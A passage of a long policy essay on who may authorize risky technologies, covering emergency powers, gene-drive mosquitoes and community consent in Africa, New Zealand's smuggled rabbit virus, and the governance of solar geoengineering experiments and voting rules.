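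They add that powerful states, armed forces and large technology companies create most of the dangerous technologies and would also control the surveillance. They would consider banning or delaying the technologies instead of watching everyone. As evidence that this can work, they cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

This objection is strong when a technology needs large laboratories or rare materials, because inspectors can watch those without watching everyone. It is weaker for easy nukes, because a government that banned them would still have to find people making them in kitchens. Banning the research that leads to them might work, but only if scientists could recognize the danger before making the discovery.

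Cremer and Kemp also cite the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who compared the emergency powers in countries' constitutions with the number of people killed in natural disasters. After accounting for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

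The correlation between broad emergency powers and disaster deaths is a reason to doubt that such powers save lives, but it does not show that they cause deaths. Countries with a history of coups may give their leaders more power and also have worse hospitals. Natural disasters are also an imperfect comparison, because emergency powers can improve the relief effort after an earthquake but cannot stop the earthquake.

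### Deciding before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the second premise of the emergency argument, that people must choose between acting fast and deliberating. She argues that people can deliberate beforehand and turn their conclusions into habits. A bystander who sees someone collapse has no time to work out how to restart circulation, but she can begin chest compressions at once if she has practised them. Doctors have already debated and tested the method. Scarry's other examples include the nuclear shelters Switzerland built for its population in peacetime and Canadian towns that agree in advance how they will help one another in a disaster.

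In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Scarry argues that nuclear weapons have removed this kind of preparation from the decision that needs it most. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that many people must debate the reasons before the killing starts. A president who can launch missiles within minutes bypasses that debate. Defenders reply that Congress could not meet before incoming missiles landed. That may justify letting a president retaliate, but not letting one person start a nuclear war.

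Deliberating in advance works best for emergencies people can roughly foresee. Nobody can rehearse a response to a wholly unknown technology, but a legislature can still decide which officials may declare an emergency, what they may do, and who will check their evidence.

### Stopping a step and taking one

The case for acting without a mandate is much stronger when the action only stops something. If an official orders a one-month delay in releasing an engineered insect, a legislature or court can overturn the order, but nobody can undo an emergency release. A society could therefore let one official impose a short pause on little evidence, while requiring far more evidence and agreement for a release.

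The pause needs a rule about what happens when it ends. Under Ackerman's proposal, extending an emergency requires increasingly large majorities, so 21 percent of legislators could eventually end one. This protects people from permanent emergency rule, but if the insect's release became legal as soon as the pause lapsed, the same 21 percent could allow an irreversible release. It would be safer if the end of the pause led to an ordinary vote on whether to license the release.

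Stopping a technology can also do permanent harm, as with a delayed vaccine or the termination shock that could follow an abrupt end to climate cooling. Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom has argued for pre-emptive action against countries developing technologies that threaten extinction, if treaties fail to control them. An air raid on a laboratory would stop the work, but it would also kill people, which cannot be undone, and might start a war. Officials who claim the power to stop a technology should therefore have to use the least destructive means that will work.

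Some emergencies may still leave no reversible option. For an asteroid, a legislature could decide in advance how likely and how damaging an impact must be before a space agency may try to deflect the asteroid, and could require independent astronomers to confirm the estimates. The agency would then already have a mandate if it had only days to act.

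## Gene drives and community consent

The self-spreading mosquitoes in the earlier examples resemble ones that researchers already breed in laboratories. The World Health Organization counted 282 million cases of malaria and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. About 95 percent of malaria deaths occur in Africa, mostly among children under five. Bed nets and insecticides reduced the disease in Uganda during the 2010s, but in 2020 and 2021 it returned to the levels from before spraying began.

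A gene drive might suppress the mosquitoes without health workers having to reach every village. As of late 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030.

### How a gene drive copies itself

A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes on one at random, so a new gene normally reaches about half of its carrier's offspring. Researchers can change those odds with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool with an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a chosen sequence. To make a gene drive, they insert the instructions for both into a chromosome at the spot the guide recognizes.

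When a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome that came from the other parent in the cells that produce eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the break using the modified chromosome as a template, which copies the drive into the gap. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, and the same copying happens in them.

Suppose the copying never fails, mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does its carriers no harm. A mosquito can then pass on the unmodified gene only if it inherited that gene from both parents. If *q* is the share of unmodified genes, the chance of this is *q*², so the share squares every generation. After *n* generations it is:

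*q*ₙ = *q*₀^(2^*n*)

If 1 percent of the genes are modified at the start, *q*₀ is 0.99. The modified share is about 2 percent after one generation, 27.5 percent after five, 72 percent after seven and 99 percent after nine. A harmless gene without a drive would stay at about 1 percent. Malaria mosquitoes can have roughly ten generations a year, but a drive would take longer to cross a continent because they mate with nearby mosquitoes.

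Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and many harm their carriers. While a drive is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy. If copying succeeds with probability *c*, and carriers have a fraction *s* fewer offspring, the drive's share changes by a factor of about (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) each generation. With 90 percent success and 20 percent fewer offspring, the factor is 1.52, so the drive still spreads quickly. An ordinary gene that reduced offspring by the same amount would lose a fifth of its share each generation. The drive would die out only if carriers had at least 47 percent fewer offspring.

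Resistance is a bigger obstacle. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and changes a few letters of DNA, so the guide RNA no longer recognizes the sequence. If the altered gene still works, mosquitoes that carry it will survive and reproduce better than those with a harmful drive, and may eventually replace them. The mosquito population would then recover, and people would have accepted the risks of a permanent release without getting a lasting benefit.

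Researchers have also designed drives that limit their own spread. One design puts the instructions for the enzyme elsewhere in the genome, where the drive doesn't copy them. The modification spreads only in mosquitoes that also inherit the enzyme, which becomes rarer if its carriers have fewer offspring. If 10 percent of mosquitoes start with the enzyme and each carrier has a tenth fewer offspring, only about 3.5 percent will have it after ten generations. Other drives spread only once they exceed some share of the population, such as a third. If a few modified mosquitoes crossed a border, such a drive would die out there, and people could remove it elsewhere by releasing enough unmodified mosquitoes.

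These designs would bring a trial closer to the small, reversible step that people can learn from. They would also limit the number of people whose consent a trial needs. But they require larger or repeated releases, which would be expensive across rural Africa, and funders may prefer a self-sustaining drive.

### Results from cages

Target Malaria's most advanced drive disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females that inherit the drive from both parents cannot lay eggs, while males and females with one copy can still pass it on. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues put 150 males with one copy into each of two cages holding 450 unmodified mosquitoes. The drive reached every mosquito within 7 generations in one cage and 11 in the other, and both populations died out. News Ghana reports that in a later study the drive suppressed populations within a year in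 larger cages designed to imitate natural conditions.

Researchers have also combined the *doublesex* drive with a gene that makes most offspring male. News Ghana dates this result to December 2025, but its description closely matches a paper that Simoni and colleagues published in 2020. In that experiment, a drive that started in 2.5 percent of the copies of the targeted gene made the populations all male in 10 to 14 generations, and they then collapsed.

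None of these cage populations developed resistance that stopped the drive, partly because most changes to the targeted part of *doublesex* leave females sterile anyway. But cages are too small to rule out rare mutations. If a working gene that the enzyme could not cut arose in one mosquito in a million, a cage of 600 observed for 20 generations would have about a 1 percent chance of producing one, while a wild population of 100 million would produce about 100 in every generation.

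Cage trials also reveal little about ecological effects. Federica Bernardini, a researcher at Imperial College, says field studies suggest that other species may fill the mosquitoes' role in the food chain. Opakrwoth Caysie, an environmental scientist quoted in Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*, warns that the mosquitoes' predators could decline and that wetlands could suffer. However, Caysie was discussing suppressing the whole *Anopheles* genus, while Target Malaria's research focuses on four of its species. Only a release would show what the effects are, and nobody could recall a self-sustaining drive.

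### The treaty decision of 2018

In November 2018 the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision 14/19, which calls on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives. Under the decision, governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientific risk assessment of that case and with measures in place to limit harm. The decision also mentions the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

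Campaigners saw this as a victory. Jim Thomas of ETC Group, which monitors new technologies, said it gave local communities the power "to step on the brakes", according to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*.

The text gives communities much less power than that. It "calls upon" governments to act but does not oblige them to. The consent clause applies only "where appropriate" and "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". It offers three standards, one of which is "approval and involvement", and says consent should be "sought or obtained". A government could therefore ask a village for consent, be refused, and release the mosquitoes anyway without contradicting the decision.

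The convention's Cartagena Protocol, which covers the handling and transfer of modified organisms, is legally binding. But *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* points out that it applies only to member states that have put its provisions into national law. A village would usually need a national law, and a court willing to enforce it, to stop a release that its government supported.

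### What consent would require

Free, prior and informed consent began as a protection for Indigenous peoples whom governments and companies wanted to move off their land. In *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019) ask what it would mean for a technology that changes an ecosystem. They draw on a 2005 United Nations report, which says that nobody may coerce or manipulate a community, and that the community must be involved before the activity begins and receive information about matters such as the project's purpose, duration and reversibility. Researchers proposing a self-sustaining drive would have to tell the community that they may have no way of reversing it.

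George and colleagues want researchers to be as open about risks and uncertainties as about benefits, and to discuss alternatives, including doing nothing. They also think a community should help choose the problem and design the project, instead of just accepting or rejecting a finished product. Consent would be a continuing process, and a community could decide to delay or to try something else. They argue this would also help researchers, because residents would raise concerns early and be less likely to withdraw suddenly.

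Consultation can change a technology. The Mice Against Ticks project proposed to reduce Lyme disease on islands off Massachusetts by releasing engineered mice. After discussions with residents, the researchers chose a method that did not use a gene drive. But the islanders were closer to the researchers in culture and wealth than African villagers are, and the sea would help contain the mice.

Even a community that controls the project has to decide who speaks for it. If researchers deal only with established leaders, they respect local custom but may never hear from people with less power. Critics in Uganda told Dialogue Earth that local leaders often make decisions in rural areas, leaving ordinary residents with little influence. Researchers can also consult other residents, but if the leaders agree to the project and many residents object, the researchers still have to decide whose answer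 counts.

### Agreement in the villages

Target Malaria seeks what it calls community agreement or acceptance. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, which reports a meeting the project helped organize, gives two reasons for avoiding the word "consent". In medical research, the word implies individual rights that may not suit a field experiment. Free, prior and informed consent is also associated with Indigenous peoples, but the project was not working in areas with recognized Indigenous groups and wanted a standard that would apply to everyone with a stake.

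The first reason is good because a single refusal would otherwise stop a release for a whole town. The second is weaker because decision 14/19 also covers local communities. The choice of word matters less than whether a village can actually refuse. If it can, "agreement" may protect the village as well as "consent" would, but residents who disagree with the rest would still be exposed. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe to people who refuse or whom nobody asks. At a minimum, researchers could owe them information, health monitoring and compensation for any harm.

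The journalist Zahra Moloo doubted that villagers in Burkina Faso had given informed consent. In an article for Project Syndicate shortly after decision 14/19, she described two visits to the area where Target Malaria planned its first release. In the centre of the village of Bana, people with political authority knew about the project and were hostile to her. Those on the outskirts talked more freely but knew much less, and the only information available came from Target Malaria. In nearby Nasso, the authorities had met the project's staff but still had questions and concerns. Several people wanted the release halted until someone had investigated the risks.

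Moloo's interviews are good evidence that some people within range of the release knew little about it. They cannot show what most villagers thought, and she made the first visit with two activists. The interviews also suggest why a developer's own videos of supportive residents prove little.

Target Malaria replied that it was "not logistically possible" to obtain consent from every person affected. Moloo answered that the technology's wide reach makes consent essential as well as hard to obtain. Winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, so she thought researchers would need consent far beyond the release site. This is a strong objection to asking only the nearest villages about a gene drive. A circle with a radius of 300 kilometres covers more area than Burkina Faso, so the people in it could realistically agree only through representatives. But the planned release used sterile males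 without a gene drive, which would leave no descendants, so the wind could not spread the modification in the same way.

### Burkina Faso withdraws

Target Malaria released the sterile males in 2019. Dialogue Earth reports that the trial ended without visible ecological harm, although critics accused the researchers of "medical colonialism". On 11 August 2025 the project released 16,000 mosquitoes of another type, engineered to have almost entirely male offspring. These could breed but, like the sterile males, had no gene drive, so the modification should have disappeared over time.

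About a week later, the government, which had come to power in a coup in 2022, suspended the project's activities and sent a team to spray the area with insecticide and kill the insects still in the laboratory. It later terminated the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria said it had complied with national law since 2012. Opponents had spread false claims that the mosquitoes carried disease or would sterilize people.

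Target Malaria's own approach required the villages to agree to the release, but even if they did, their agreement did not settle the matter. This is consistent with decision 14/19, which makes consent one condition of a release but does not entitle communities to a release. That is reasonable for a self-sustaining drive, because the mosquitoes would reach many people outside the consenting villages, whom a national government is better placed to represent. But the mosquitoes released in 2025 were expected to affect mainly the people living nearby, so the government had less reason to override them.

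We also can't infer from the refusal what people in Burkina Faso wanted. The government was unelected, and its decision followed a disinformation campaign. Some citizens did oppose the project. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because he thinks reducing mosquito numbers could have unpredictable effects. But without a vote or a reliable survey, nobody knows how many agreed with him.

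An unelected government's refusal of a gene drive still deserves more respect than its approval would. A later government can invite the researchers back but could not recall a self-sustaining drive, although people may die from malaria while the refusal stands. People asked to accept a risk are also entitled to refuse for poor reasons, whereas consent based on false information is defective. That does not excuse the disinformation, which could just as easily have persuaded people to accept a dangerous release.

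The trial's design also made it possible for the government to stop it. The modification would fade without further releases, so workers did not have to kill every mosquito. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, a few survivors might have been enough to restart the spread.

### Who should decide for Africa

*Ethical Considerations for Gene Drive* argues that the people who would use the technology and live with it should ultimately decide its fate in their communities, but notes that most discussion of the subject takes place without them. Supporters and opponents of gene drives in Africa both object to outsiders making the decision.

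Ifedayo Adetifa, the former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, thinks African countries should assess the evidence independently, own the data and make the final decision. He also asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. Charles Mugoya, Target Malaria's regulatory affairs manager for Africa, says African states should not merely receive technologies developed abroad, though he works for a developer that needs their approval. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate genetic methods of controlling disease.

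National control would answer much of the complaint about colonialism, but it would not protect neighbouring countries, since a drive approved by one country could spread to all of them. Uganda, whose Virus Research Institute is studying modified mosquitoes in a laboratory, has land borders with five other countries. Letting any of the six release a self-sustaining drive alone would invite the unilateralist's curse, while giving each a veto could let one country block a good malaria programme. A regional agreement could instead require approval from most of the countries at risk and set up a fund to compensate any country that is harmed.

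International bodies have so far set only loose limits. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN 2025), whose members include governments and conservation groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and other biological systems. While preparing it, the organization held its first citizens' assembly, which made 80 recommendations. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. It calls for separate assessments of risks and benefits, and asks developers to acknowledge communities' right to agree or refuse at every stage. Refusal would have little effect once a self-sustaining drive had been released.

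The same congress rejected a moratorium on genetic interventions in natural ecosystems (News Ghana, 2025). The IUCN counts the votes of governments and non-governmental members separately, and a motion needs a majority in both groups. This stops either group from outvoting the other, but it does not give a vote to villagers whom neither group represents well. The policy is guidance for the IUCN's own members, so it could not authorize or forbid a release in Burkina Faso.

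Parties to the biodiversity convention have also continued to negotiate. Before their 2024 conference, an expert group examined gene drives and other subjects, such as self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, and proposed precautionary measures to fill gaps in regulation, according to Third World Network. At the conference, the parties adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, which the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) welcomed as a turning point. Governments argued over synthetic biology throughout a week of talks in Nairobi in July 2026. Nyingi and Kantai (2026) reported in *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific* that, after further talks in August, several recommendations sent to the next full conference still contained heavily disputed wording.

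That conference, held in Yerevan in October 2026, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. The convention's executive secretary, Astrid Schomaker, said the test would be what governments changed when they returned home. For gene drives, that test includes whether governments give communities a legally enforceable right to refuse.

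### New Zealand's rabbit virus

Laws and consent procedures work only if people who want a release obey them. In 1995 a virus that kills rabbits escaped from a trial on an island off South Australia and spread across the mainland. New Zealand farmers, who were losing pasture to rabbits, wanted it too. In July 1997 officials refused an application to import it, partly because they doubted they knew enough about its effects.

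By late August someone had smuggled the virus into the country. Farmers then spread it by mincing the organs of infected rabbits in kitchen blenders and putting the mixture on bait. The government could not recall the virus and soon legalized spreading it. The virus killed many rabbits, but others survived and became immune, and in some areas the population recovered.

The farmers could ignore a refusal more easily than Target Malaria could in Burkina Faso. They needed only infected material and a blender, and the authorities did not know who they were, whereas Target Malaria worked openly from a laboratory that the government could close. Few people can build a gene drive today, but moving insects out of an existing breeding colony takes much less skill. Developers who want communities to have a real choice therefore need to guard their colonies as well as consult residents.

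Under the IUCN policy, those who release organisms without authorization should be responsible for the harm they cause. That might deter a company with assets to lose, but it is less likely to deter a smuggler nobody can identify. In New Zealand, officials refused to allow the virus, but it was in the country less than two months later.

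## Solar geoengineering and public authorization

The farmers who spread the rabbit virus needed little more than a blender. Dimming sunlight would take a fleet of large aircraft, which nobody could hide, but a powerful enough government might be able to do it openly.

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most studied method of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth's surface cooled by 0.2 to 0.6°C within a year, as Poulin (2026) notes in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Spraying would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify. In computer models, average rainfall worldwide falls when spraying holds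 temperatures steady while carbon dioxide keeps rising.

### Who could pay for it and who could get away with it

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cost little for something that would change the climate of the whole planet. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs*, estimated an average of 2.25 billion dollars a year over the first 15 years, with about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by 4,000 each year. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* estimates the cost of a larger programme at about 18 billion dollars a year for each degree of warming avoided, which is roughly 2 percent of US military spending in 2023.

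Aircraft and political power limit who could deploy solar geoengineering more than money does. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would need at least a hundred aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist, and only about ten countries have the aerospace companies to build them. They think only the United States and China, of these countries, are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition.

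They chose an extreme scenario that they do not consider sensible. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, more countries could manage a smaller programme over the Arctic and Antarctic, because modified versions of existing aircraft could reach the lower stratosphere there. The unilateralist's curse is weaker when so few actors can go ahead alone, but other countries would find it hardest to stop the two that could do the most.

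### What happens if the spraying stops

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, worked out when abruptly ending the spraying could cause termination shock, the rapid return of the warming that the particles had been offsetting. If the aircraft stopped flying, about 92 percent of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month and about half after eight months. The oceans would delay the warming further. About a quarter of the eventual rise in temperature would come within a year of an abrupt change and about half within a decade.

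If the spraying had been offsetting 1.5°C of warming, stopping it for good would bring back about 0.75°C in ten years, in addition to any warming from new emissions. By comparison, the planet warms by at most about 0.5°C per decade in the most extreme emissions scenario that climate scientists commonly use.

Parker and Irvine conclude that a termination shock would occur only if the spraying was cooling the planet substantially, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. If the spraying had cooled the planet by 0.4°C or less, governments could stop at once without causing more than about 0.2°C of extra warming per decade. To stay within the same limit, they would have to phase out a larger programme over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

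They also think a shock is less likely than most commentators assume. Terrorists would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and any country with a spare fleet would have months to resume the flights. World output would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the spraying cost the twenty largest economies over 1 percent of their remaining output. A government that wanted to end the spraying abruptly would have to stop every other country able to continue it.

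This is a convincing answer to fears of sabotage or a recession. It is less convincing for a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, which could ground every fleet and leave the survivors to face rapid warming as well. It also depends on governments taking cheap precautions, and Parker and Irvine acknowledge that governments failed to take them before the flooding of New Orleans and the accident at Fukushima.

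If several countries keep spare fleets so that nobody can end the programme suddenly, the people it harms can't end it either. Parker and Irvine accept that a minority, and conceivably a majority, might suffer serious damage and be unable to stop the programme. Spare fleets would also let more countries start spraying on their own.

Deployment is fairly reversible at first and becomes less so as the cooling grows. If a government stopped after spraying for a few years, most of the particles would fall out within two years, though any deaths from a drought the spraying had caused would be irreversible. A programme masking 1.5°C of warming would take about 75 years to phase out safely, so many of the people who voted to end it would die before it ended. The masked warming would still return unless people had removed enough carbon dioxide from the air. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture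 for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites calculations that about 70 percent of the extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air a century after all emissions stopped, and about 40 percent after a thousand years.

### The country that wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to others, which economists call free riding. Weitzman argued that geoengineering has the opposite problem because it is so cheap. Each country can add as much cooling as it likes, and he assumed that nobody else could easily cancel it. The country that wants the most cooling, which he called the free driver, therefore sets the temperature for everyone.

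Weitzman's remedy is a voting rule that depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. He gave each degree of excess cooling a harm of λ and each degree of missing cooling a harm of 1 − λ. A little more cooling then does more good than harm only if the share of people who want it is greater than λ. Weitzman suggested, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, which makes λ three quarters. An increase in cooling would then need 75 percent of the vote, while 25 percent would be enough for a reduction.

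For example, suppose ten countries of equal population want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0°C of cooling. If each tenth of a degree too little does one unit of harm to a country and each tenth too much does three, the total harm is:

- 135 if the tenth country acts alone and cools the planet by 1.0°C
- 55 if nobody does anything
- 37 if the countries follow Weitzman's rule, which stops at 0.3°C because only seven of the ten want more

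Here the free driver leaves the world worse off than no geoengineering would, and the vote does better than either.

This rule avoids part of Schwartzberg's objection that supermajorities protect the status quo. It favours less cooling, whatever the current level, so people harmed by an existing programme need only a quarter of the votes to reduce it. But the model leaves out how fast the temperature changes. A quarter of voters could cause a termination shock by ending a large programme overnight, so the rule would need to limit how fast cooling could be reduced. Requiring a fresh vote before the cooling passed 0.4°C would also make sense, while people could still stop safely if they changed their minds.

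Weitzman called his proposal naive. His result requires everyone to have the same λ, although a country facing deadly heat may think too little cooling is the worse mistake. He also noted that few international votes have ever been binding. His scheme would give countries votes in proportion to population, so the United States would have about 4 percent and India and China together about 35 percent, enough to block any increase. Yet Horton and colleagues think the United States is one of the two countries that could ignore the result.

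If one country used solar geoengineering, others might threaten to cancel the cooling, for instance by releasing a gas that warms the planet. *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) suggests that such a threat could deter a country from acting alone, but could also make conflict more likely.

### Four disputed experiments

Nobody has yet sprayed enough to cool the planet. Disputes so far have been about experiments, most of them very small. SPICE was a publicly funded British project to test equipment for delivering particles. Researchers at Harvard designed SCoPEx to study how particles behave in the stratosphere. The University of Washington's Alameda experiment tested a sprayer for marine cloud brightening, which would use sea salt to make low clouds reflect more sunlight. Make Sunsets is an American start-up that sells "cooling credits"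 and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide.

| Experiment | Physical scale | Who had a say beforehand | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, England, 2011 | About 150 litres of water, sprayed from a hose 1 km up | The public research councils and their review panel | Environmental groups, including ETC Group | The researchers postponed the test and cancelled it in 2012 |
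| SCoPEx, Sweden, 2021 | No particles on the first flight; up to about 2 kg of chalk dust on later ones | An advisory committee with no Swedish or Saami member | The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups | The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 |
| Alameda, California, 2024 | Salt spray from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier | The museum that runs the ship, but not the city council | The city council | City officials halted the spraying, and the council voted unanimously against resuming it |
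| Make Sunsets, Mexico, 2022 | A few grams of sulphur dioxide in balloons | Nobody | The Mexican government | Mexico announced a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States |

None of these could have affected the climate. By 2025 Make Sunsets had released about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, according to Poulin. The programme that Horton and colleagues describe would use at least a million tonnes of sulphur a year, about twenty million times the 0.05 tonnes of sulphur in all of Make Sunsets' releases.

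Physical danger did not decide what happened either. Consultants hired by the city of Alameda found no measurable health risk to residents, but the council had not known about the experiment until it appeared in *The New York Times*. The SPICE researchers cancelled their test partly because of a dispute over a patent application and Britain's lack of rules for such experiments. If objections stop only the researchers who are willing to listen, the least careful people will do the experiments. SCoPEx had an advisory committee and ended without releasing anything, while Make Sunsets asked nobody and was still launching balloons in February 2026.

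### Whether a harmless test needs consent

In its letter of February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, complained that nobody had consulted the Saami about the balloon flight and argued that the flight was a step towards a technology with potentially catastrophic effects. Evidence that the balloon itself was safe would not address either objection.

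Small steps can lead to larger ones by giving people a reason to continue. Documents that journalists obtained in 2025 showed that the team behind the Alameda experiment had planned a later test over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. It says it would deploy its particles only for governments, but its investors will make little money unless some government buys the particles.

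How much this matters depends on whether people can still refuse later. Suppose four more decisions lie between a first test and full deployment. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusal, the test leads to deployment about 6 percent of the time. If careers and investments reduce the chance of refusal to 10 percent at each decision, that rises to about 66 percent. Researchers have abandoned all three projects in the table, which suggests that refusal is still possible. But the projects were small, and few people stood to lose much money.

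The public may also distinguish between testing and deployment. In British workshops on SPICE, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues found that almost all participants were willing to let the test proceed, but very few were comfortable with using the technology.

It is also unclear whose consent a test would need. People living near a launch site can reasonably demand a say about noise, falling equipment and the use of their land. But they have the same stake in cooling the planet as people in Lagos or Lima, so their agreement could not authorize it for anyone else. Researchers can also look for another town if one refuses.

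A better requirement would be to keep the later decisions open. Funders could publish all results, refuse to support patents and promise not to pay for a larger test until a public body had approved it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is spending 57 million pounds on the subject, partly does this. It plans a few small outdoor experiments on questions that cannot be answered with models, and says it will publish environmental assessments and consult local people first. But consulting local people does not settle who would decide on larger experiments.

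Small tests also cannot show what people most need to know, such as how a decade of cooling would affect the Indian monsoon. Scientists can release a few kilograms of dust to learn how particles clump together, but that is too little to show effects on the climate. Parker and Irvine suggest that scientists could cool the planet by a few tenths of a degree, study the effects, and then safely stop. That would be an experiment on everyone, so it would need the same authorization as deployment.

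### Banning research or continuing it

Hundreds of researchers have signed a 2022 proposal for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments and refuse to grant patents. Supporters think that existing international institutions could never control the technology fairly, and that the hope of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

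Defenders of research reply that people cannot make a good decision in ignorance. The physicist David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, said in September 2026 that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers", and that the harms of modest cooling looked small compared with the benefits (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026)). But a United Nations Environment Programme report the same month found major gaps in knowledge and no scientific support for treating the technology as a viable response to climate change, according to Mathur (2026) in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*.

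A ban on research would prevent people from learning whatever they could by waiting, including evidence against deployment. It would also leave research to countries that refused to join the ban, possibly including the United States and China. These are good arguments for allowing modelling and the study of volcanoes, but weaker ones for allowing outdoor experiments. Keith himself said that trusted assessment of existing science is needed much more than new science.

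### Whether democracies could run it

Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues argued in *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix* (2013) that solar geoengineering is at odds with democratic politics. They expected its uneven and uncertain effects to cause conflicts that existing institutions would struggle to handle. Because it would act on the whole planet at once, they thought it would require autocratic control. They also expected governments to have different and changing reasons for using it, and commercial interests to come to shape it.

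Horton and six co-authors replied in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018), denying that a technology has a fixed political character. They argued that democracies already manage bitter conflicts and that nobody has a basic democratic right to opt out of a collective decision. They also thought solar geoengineering might not need unusual control by experts and might not concentrate power. They did not claim that countries would use it democratically in practice.

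Horton and his co-authors are right that a decision can be democratic even if people cannot opt out of it. A pacifist has to live under the protection of her country's army, but she can vote on its budget. A farmer in Bangladesh has no such say in an American spraying programme. Even if most citizens of the country responsible supported a deployment, the rest of the world might not have authorized it.

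Szerszynski and colleagues make a stronger point about uncertainty. If the monsoon failed during the spraying, scientists might be unable to tell whether the spraying caused it. Neither the farmers seeking compensation nor the government could then prove their case. Voters could still remove the government, but its successor would inherit a programme that might take decades to end. This is a serious burden on democracy, though democratic countries also have to look after nuclear waste for decades and have remained democratic.

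### Bans, rivalry and public opinion

In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology, and that rules are lagging behind. According to Mathur, the European Union has offered 35 million euros for research on detecting an intervention and tracing who was responsible. Detection would make a joint decision easier to enforce, but countries have not yet agreed on how to make one.

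A 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity is the closest thing to a worldwide rule. It asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies. Like the convention's decision on gene drives, it is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on the subject, but withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree.

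Tennessee and Florida have banned the deployment of solar geoengineering. Poulin notes that some of the American legislation confuses geoengineering with "chemtrails", aircraft trails falsely believed to contain chemicals for controlling people. The bans can do little to protect residents, because particles released elsewhere would dim the sunlight over both states too.

Most solar geoengineering research is done in rich countries, although the Degrees Initiative, a non-governmental organization, funds 170 researchers in the Global South. In 2023, African environment ministers called for an international arrangement to prevent the technology's use. Public opinion may be more favourable. In a 2024 study, Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in 30 countries and found more support for climate intervention in the Global South than in the Global North. Respondents in the Global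 South tended to be younger and felt more threatened by climate change.

Those answers are weak evidence of what people would accept, and not a mandate, since few respondents can have known much about the technology and nobody was offering them a programme. People in the Global South were also more worried that solar geoengineering would distribute risks unequally between rich and poor countries. Horton and colleagues recommend talks between the United States and China, as the countries most able to act, but add that governments should find ways to represent other countries' interests. Those countries would have most of the votes under Weitzman's rule, but in US-China talks they would have only the influence that the two governments gave them.

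## Messages to extraterrestrial intelligence

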